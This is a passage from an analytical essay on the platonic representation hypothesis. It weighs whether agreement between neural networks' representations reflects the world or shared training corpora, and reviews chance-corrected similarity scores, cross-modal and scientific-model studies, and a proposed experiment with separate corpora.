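$$I(W; M_1,\dots,M_n) \le I(W; C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. No number of models can contain more information about the world $W$ than the corpus does. More models can reveal more of what is in the corpus, since one of them may have learned a regularity that the others missed. Their agreement cannot show that the regularity holds outside the corpus, because they would have agreed just as well on a consistent fiction. Models trained separately on the same fantasy novels would agree about which city lies north of which river.

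A philosophical objection leads to the same conclusion. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence for the platonic hypothesis cannot solve the disjunction problem. In the usual example, an animal has an inner state that occurs when it sees a horse and occasionally when it sees a cow on a dark night. Correlation alone does not show whether the state represents only horses or both horses and badly lit cows. For language models, what is true and what people have written are correlated almost everywhere, so a similarity score is consistent with the models representing either the world or the text. The paper suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

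Real models fall between the two diagrams because their training corpora overlap, and even separate corpora contain copies of the same earlier texts. Quanta Magazine accordingly ranks convergence between models trained on the same data as the weakest evidence, between those trained on different datasets as more compelling, and between those trained on entirely different kinds of data as stronger still.

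### What convergence would be evidence of

On the ancestry reading, models trained on one corpus are like manuscripts copied from one original. Their agreement helps to reconstruct the original, and more copies make the reconstruction better, but it isn't evidence that the original is accurate. If 78 models date the bridge to 1907, an investigator can be fairly sure that the web pages they were trained on do too. All the models together would count as a single case for the platonic representation hypothesis, and that case would be only as reliable as the people who wrote those pages.

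The environment reading gives convergence more weight. Flippers in two lineages show that flippers are useful in water, and a French detector in two models shows that detecting French is useful for predicting the text. This is stronger evidence than a copied date, because the detector had to form separately in each model. But the models' environment is the corpus and the loss, and the world affects the models only through them. The separate origins are therefore evidence about which features help predict the corpus. To show that the world makes a feature useful, a researcher would have to find the same feature in models trained on different corpora.

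If only copied weights make models relatives, the number of independent cases changes again. Two of the five kinds of vision model in the comparison with language were CLIP and a fine-tuned version of CLIP, which would count as close relatives. Separately initialized models would count as unrelated, including the 49 small networks, which each started from different random weights. If those networks had all been trained the same way, their agreement would show that the training reliably produces a feature whatever the starting weights, just as tans on many unrelated people show what strong sun does to skin. But they learned from different sets of images, which makes them better evidence than networks trained on the same set, though they all shared a design and a learning objective.

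On the inherited-environment reading, the people who made the corpus had their own contact with the world and passed on a version of it in which numbers are written in base ten, colours have names and certain topics get most of the attention. Convergence would then be evidence of how a culture has organized its experience. The facts force some of this organization on any culture, and the rest is convention. Comparing models trained on the writings of two communities with little contact could help to separate the conventional part from the rest, although almost no modern corpora are that isolated.

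### Whether changing the label helps

A defender of the platonic hypothesis might hope that if training data is an environment and not an ancestor, the similarity of networks is good evidence for the hypothesis, because we can learn a lot about present conditions from convergent resemblances but little from inherited ones.

Felsenstein considered something like this escape. He allowed that if traits responded almost instantly to natural selection in the current environment, a biologist could compare a trait with an environment and ignore ancestry. But he added that two traits might then be correlated only because both responded to some common environmental factor, and he doubted that the influence of ancestry is often absent. Bromham and colleagues reply similarly to the argument that cultures adapt too fast for history to matter. They say that fast change is no reason to skip the correction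 for ancestry, and that researchers should test whether related cultures have similar traits.

Calling the shared corpus a common environment instead of a common ancestor is not enough to rescue the hypothesis. It changes how we interpret the corpus's effect on the models, but both models still get their information about the world through the same corpus. If that corpus contains a mistaken date, the models' errors correlate equally strongly whether both adapted to the mistake or both inherited it.

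Image classifiers and diffusion models stay largely similar when they learn from different items from the same source. This gives a defender of the hypothesis limited support, because it rules out the explanation that the models merely memorized the same items. They may still all have learned the peculiarities of that source.

For a fixed set of models and a fixed question, it doesn't matter whether shared training data is called ancestry or environment. A statistician can calculate the effective sample size from how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlate, and the result is the same under either name.

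However, nobody has a complete table of those correlations, so researchers have to guess them from what they know about the models' histories. Claessens and colleagues show how much depends on guessing well. In their simulations with strong dependence on location, the rate of false findings stayed above 50% whether they controlled for language families, latitude or longitude. Similarly, a map would not reveal the connection between Tonga and Tuvalu, which are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs because both descend from one Polynesian population.

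Each reading is a guess about how to group the models. If copied weights matter, a researcher should group models by the model they started from. If particular documents matter, the groups should follow overlaps between corpora, and if the kind of task matters, they should follow the loss and the labels. These groupings can give quite different effective sample sizes for the same 78 models. A researcher could drop the words "homology" and "convergence" from the analysis but would still have to address the questions behind them.

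### The corpus as an effect of the world

The best reply on behalf of the hypothesis is that training data reflects the world because it comes from the world. Phillip Isola, one of the four people who proposed the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". Gyges makes a similar argument in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, saying that every mention of an egg online derives from actual eggs. He considers the objection that all the models are "the fruit of the same tree planted in the same soil", but finds it unlikely because image models trained without captions still align with text models.

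The first part of the reply is right, and the single-corpus diagram can be too pessimistic, because a corpus has many writers who can be independent witnesses. If 10,000 people mention that Paris is the capital of France and their errors correlate at only 0.01, they count as about 99 independent witnesses, which is plenty. The hundreds of pages about the bridge all repeat one careless writer, so they count as one. In the terms used above, $u$ is tiny for Paris and large for the bridge. A model trained on the corpus can therefore be a good guide to the world, but the evidence comes from the writers. One accurate model would pass that evidence on, and the agreement of 77 others would only confirm that the first had learned the corpus correctly.

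It also takes an outside check to tell a fact like the capital of France from a mistake like the date of the bridge. Huh and colleagues offer something of this kind. Language models that aligned better with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose correct answers don't depend on what people have written on the web. One would expect this if alignment tracks accuracy. But larger models tend to do better at both, so alignment and mathematical skill could rise together without either depending on the other.

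Gyges's argument from image models is stronger, because pictures and text are different records of the world. He assumes by default that the two are uncorrelated, and says that the evidence rejects this. A score of 0.16, where chance gives about 0.01, is evidence against pure coincidence, but it doesn't show which common cause is responsible. Candidates include the world itself and the people who decide what to photograph and what to describe. Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher who advised three of the hypothesis's four proposers and thinks they are wrong, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. He said that most data is harder to translate, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

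Huh and colleagues' own study of colour illustrates what remains uncertain. They counted which colours lie within four pixels of each other in small photographs and used the PMI values to arrange the colours in space. They also arranged 20 colour words using language models' representations of them. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. The two sources shared no pictures, so this is closer to the diagram with separate corpora. Yet people choose colour words by how things look to them, and engineers design cameras to record the colours that human eyes distinguish. The text and the photographs therefore both depend on human vision as well as on the world, and both omit the ultraviolet patterns that bees see on flowers.

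## What models trained on different data show

The best evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis would be agreement between models whose training data had no common source. Several recent studies compare models trained on very different data. Some of the agreement they find comes from how the scores are calculated, so it helps to know how much remains after correcting for this.

### Correcting the scores for chance

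CKA is usually above zero even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that each of two networks gives every input a vector of $d$ independent random numbers. For $n$ inputs, their CKA is about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, that score is 0.2 for vectors of 256 numbers and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. Larger models tend to have longer vectors, so scores can rise with model size even if the models have learned nothing in common. The effect is weaker in real networks, where the numbers in a vector are far from independent.

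Searching for the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, also inflates scores, because each pair is another chance for a high score by luck. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects by working out what the same two models would score if their inputs did not correspond. For pictures and captions, the procedure is as follows:

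1. Calculate the score $s$ for the real pairs of pictures and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one, and calculate the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st from the bottom as a threshold, $\tau$. Unrelated representations would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

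$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If a study reports only the highest-scoring pair of layers, each shuffle has to apply to all the layers at once, and the threshold has to come from the highest score in each shuffle.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a pair of wide models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45, and a pair of narrow models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.09 for the wide pair and 0.25 for the narrow pair.

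*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose steadily with model size. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction, so the same inputs seem to be neighbours across models, but the distances between them seem to differ. The paper proposes this narrower claim as the "Aristotelian" representation hypothesis.

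Shuffling removes similarity due to chance, but not similarity due to shared training data. Two copies of one model would still get a perfect score. Two untrained networks that preserve the distances between their inputs would also score above chance, because shuffling destroys their agreement too. A corrected score must therefore be compared with scores from untrained networks, and it cannot show whether two corpora had a common source.

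### How local the remaining agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the neighbourhoods in these tests are fairly broad. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures are about 1% of the collection. If the collection contains only ten or so cars, any two competent models will treat them as neighbours. With thousands of cars, a vision model may pick those photographed from the same angle, while a language model may pick captions that mention the same make.

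Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. That is still far above chance, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as two crops of one picture. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language held steady as the collection grew if the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of its size.

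The agreement that survived the shuffling correction is therefore mostly about broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *From Plato to Aristotle*, where they mathematically order criteria for alignment from weak to strong. Neighbour overlap is among the weakest, and the convergence proposed in the platonic hypothesis is the strongest.

The tendency for more capable language models to align better with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models against a fixed set of vision models. Recent language models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge but did not align better with vision. The trend partly continued when the team measured ability by next-word prediction or a common-sense test. Using a fixed vision model may limit how far alignment can rise, though alignment levelled off in the same way with four sizes of the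 vision model DINOv2.

Scores also fell when each picture had up to 11 captions, or each caption up to 12 pictures. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to the score, not the models. When a caption has several pictures, the nearest neighbour of one picture may be another picture of the same scene, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be about something else. A version of the score that accounts for this stayed stable.

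Short captions may leave out most of what a picture shows, and so understate how much vision and language models agree. Koepke and colleagues therefore used an AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad dimensions, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with one another. The figure was only 51–58% when the researchers ranked the distances between all the pictures, but 77–85% when they ranked distances within a single category, so the models disagree about more than fine detail.

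Language models agreed with one another almost perfectly about this detail, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Their agreement could come from similar training text or from the test's inputs, because the language models all read identical captions while the vision models saw the photographs. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

### Photographs against text

The less two corpora have in common, the harder it is to attribute their models' agreement to a shared source. But even quite different kinds of data can share something.

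| Training data of the two models | What the data may still share |
|---|---|
| Different web pages | Earlier texts that both repeat, a language and its conventions |
| Photographs and text | People's choice of what to record, and the categories they use |
| Molecules written as strings and molecules as positions of atoms | The choice of molecules, and the theory behind any calculated values |

A vision model trained without captions has no training files in common with a language model, although people chose the contents of both corpora.

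*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 vision models and 19 language models by direction instead of distance. It tests whether the step from one input's representation to another's points the same way in two models, which can happen even if the models place those inputs at different positions.

To do this, they reduced each model's vectors to 500 dimensions and rescaled them so that every dimension varied equally. They then used 10,000 pictures with captions to find the rotation that best fitted one model's vectors to the other's, and tested it on different pictures. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' vectors for input $i$ after this rotation, the score for a pair of inputs is

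$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\; b_i-b_j),$$

which is 1 if the two steps point in exactly the same direction. Shang and colleagues also calculated it for concepts, such as "dog", by averaging the vectors of many examples.

| Models compared | Single pictures or captions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| A vision model and a language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

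Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the architecture alone does not produce this agreement. Shang and colleagues conclude that models converge on a shared reality that is more visible in directions than in positions. Part of this difference comes from their method, because they added each model's average vector back before comparing positions. This lowers the position score if the averages differ, but does not affect the direction score, because the average cancels out of every direction.

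They also acknowledge that completely independent training data is "unattainable" at the scale of today's large models. The Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models in their sample were all trained on overlapping web corpora. They offer three partial defences, and the most convincing is the comparison between vision and language. A Llama model scored 0.306 with a DINO model, trained on images alone, and 0.311 with a CLIP model, trained on images and captions. Training on captions therefore made almost no difference to the score, but both vision models were still trained on pictures that people chose to take.

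Shang and colleagues also point to a score of 0.38 between a model trained on ImageNet and one trained on a far larger set of web images. The two collections are different, but ImageNet's photographs also came from the web. Their remaining defence is that untrained networks score near zero, which is evidence against architecture as the explanation but not against shared data. They describe separating shared data from shared world structure as an open question.

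### Whether models converge towards language

If human description is what photographs and text have in common, vision models might be converging on the way people talk about the world. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue for something close to this in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*. They compared 29 language models, 22 vision models and 7 models of three-dimensional shapes, using a score that can change when the two models being compared are swapped.

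The score measures how often a round trip succeeds. Each trip starts with a picture and its caption, takes the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and then takes the ten nearest neighbours of each of those items in a vision model. It succeeds if the original picture is among them. Trips from the language model to the vision model succeeded 57.7% of the time, compared with 56.6% in the opposite order. For language and three-dimensional shapes, the figures were 62.8% and 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues take the differences as a sign that other kinds of model move towards the structure of language.

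That would fit the inherited-environment reading, in which a corpus transmits a culture's way of organizing experience, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap between vision and language is about one percentage point. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on artificial data, packing one set of points more tightly than the other was enough to produce a gap. A different directional measure gave the opposite result for vision and three-dimensional shapes, though that measure is sensitive to vector length.

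Zhang and colleagues also compared only finished models, so they did not observe any model moving towards language. The gap did not grow with model size, though one might expect it to if more capable models were getting closer to language. In the tests with shapes, the text for each object was just its category name and a brief description, so objects in the same category had similar texts. That similarity alone could make the language models' vectors cluster tightly.

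### Molecules, materials and proteins

Data about atoms depends less on what people find worth describing. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most trained on scientific data. Some take molecules as strings of characters, some take the positions of their atoms, and others work with proteins. The sample also included general language models. The researchers gave different models the same structures and compared their representations, mainly with a score based on nearest neighbours.

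Models that read strings were more closely aligned with models that use atomic positions than Huh and colleagues' vision models were with their language models. Alignment between protein sequence models and protein structure models was nearly twice as strong as the best result for small molecules. Materials models that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to the best model's.

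Some of these pairs had unusually separate training data. Molformer learned from text strings representing molecules in the PubChem and ZINC databases, while the Orb models learned from the atomic positions and calculated energies of materials. The data differed in content, format and task, yet the models aligned when tested on small molecules. This is one of the cleanest comparisons available, but small molecules were unfamiliar to the Orb models. The alignment may reflect little more than which atoms each molecule contains, which any network that preserves its input could record.

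The same study also found that, on molecules very different from their training data, nearly all the materials models produced similar representations that lacked important information. By global measures, these representations were more alike than the models' representations of familiar materials. A high similarity score can therefore mean that two models' representations lack the same information.

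On familiar materials, the models clustered by training dataset. A model with the eSEN architecture trained on the OMat24 dataset was more similar to a model with another architecture trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on different data. On unfamiliar molecules, the models clustered by architecture instead. If all these models were approaching one representation of matter, the choice of dataset should make less difference as they improve. Edamadaka and colleagues accept that current models are limited by their data.

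The MACE-OFF family of models predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it reached a local optimum, a solution that works for a narrow range of molecules, and note that an Orb model did better on a broader test. But MACE-OFF also trained on a dataset of molecules that no other model in the study used, which may have led it to a different and equally usable representation.

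The models shared more training data than their variety suggests. Of the 31 models trained on atomic positions in materials, 30 were trained on at least one of OMat24, MPTrj and sAlex. All three models that take only molecular strings as input were trained on PubChem. Every protein model was trained on the sequence collection UniRef50, the structures in the Protein Data Bank, or both.

The training energies for all 30 materials models also come from the same version of density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave. If that version is wrong about some kind of chemical bond, all the models will learn the mistake, just as every model trained on the same web pages learns the wrong date for the bridge. Training one group of models on calculated energies and another on laboratory measurements would remove this common source of error.

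### Training data against other causes

Among scientific models, the training dataset seemed to matter more than the architecture. Among vision models, the training objective stands out. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images to test whether two models that are alike on one set, such as everyday objects, are also alike on another, such as flowers or medical images. The average correlation between sets was 0.756, so a pair's similarity carried over fairly well but not perfectly.

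The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Models that had learned from images without labels or captions gave the most consistent results, while models trained on images with captions were the most alike. But the apparent effect of the objective could be partly an effect of the data, because the two varied together. Only models trained with captions had used the largest collections, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet had learned from category labels. Ciernik and colleagues also classified the models' training data mainly by size, which is weak evidence of whether two collections share a source.

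Ciernik and colleagues' results also bear on the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They found many pairs of models that were accurate on ImageNet but had quite different representations, and no such pairs on datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers. They suggest that varied photographs offer many contextual clues, whereas telling closely related flowers apart leaves a model fewer options.

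Different vision networks may share only a small part of their representations. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found common dimensions in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to human brain activity. Koepke and colleagues found a comparable result between vision and language, where agreement on the ranking of distances peaked when they kept only three dimensions. Training on different data may therefore lead models to the same broad structure, but not necessarily to the same details.

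*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares language models trained on two English corpora, OpenWebText and The Pile, using 1,418 snapshots of models with three architectures. For both corpora, the models' predictions early in training mostly followed how often each word occurs. Later they followed which words occur in pairs, then in longer sequences.

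Michaelov and colleagues compared each model with word counts from its own corpus, so the counts can differ between corpora while the order of learning stays the same. The order therefore looks more like an adaptation to predicting text than something copied from the text. But the researchers measured the models' predictions, not their representations, and the corpora are not fully separate, because the Pile includes OpenWebText2, a later collection built in much the same way as OpenWebText.

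### A more decisive experiment

It may be impossible to train the largest models on completely independent data, but small models would be enough to test the principle. An experimenter could train models with the same architecture and objective on corpora from separate sources, giving each model its own random starting weights. The corpora could be Latin and Chinese texts written before 1500, since their authors had little contact. Both would be small by current standards, and the test passages would need translations, which could introduce similarities.

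A simulated world would give more control. Several programs could describe the same simulated events, each with its own vocabulary, selection of details and mistakes. The experimenter would know what had happened and could check whether models agreed on the truth or only on the descriptions.

Two corpora would not be enough, because training more models on them would add little independent evidence. Six corpora would give 15 pairs to compare.

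The experimenter would need to apply the shuffling correction to the scores, compute them for several neighbourhood sizes, and compare them with scores from untrained copies of the models. The experimenter could then calculate how much of the learned similarity remains when the models don't share a corpus.

The experimenter should test arbitrary traits, such as a wrong date or an odd spelling, as well as features that help with prediction. An arbitrary trait shared by models trained on supposedly separate corpora would reveal a common source, as a mistake shared by two manuscripts does.

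| Useful feature appears with both corpora | Arbitrary traits match across corpora | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The models developed the feature separately, because something common to both sets of events makes it useful |
| Yes | Yes | The corpora have a common source, which may also explain the useful feature |
| No | No | The feature depends on one corpus's contents or conventions |
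| No | Yes | The corpora have a common source, but it does not reliably produce the feature |

If the models share a useful feature but no arbitrary traits, the feature could still come partly from their shared architecture. Repeating the experiment with a second architecture would show whether the feature depends on the first one. The experimenter would have to choose which arbitrary traits to compare before looking at the models, because a long enough search would probably find a few matches by chance.
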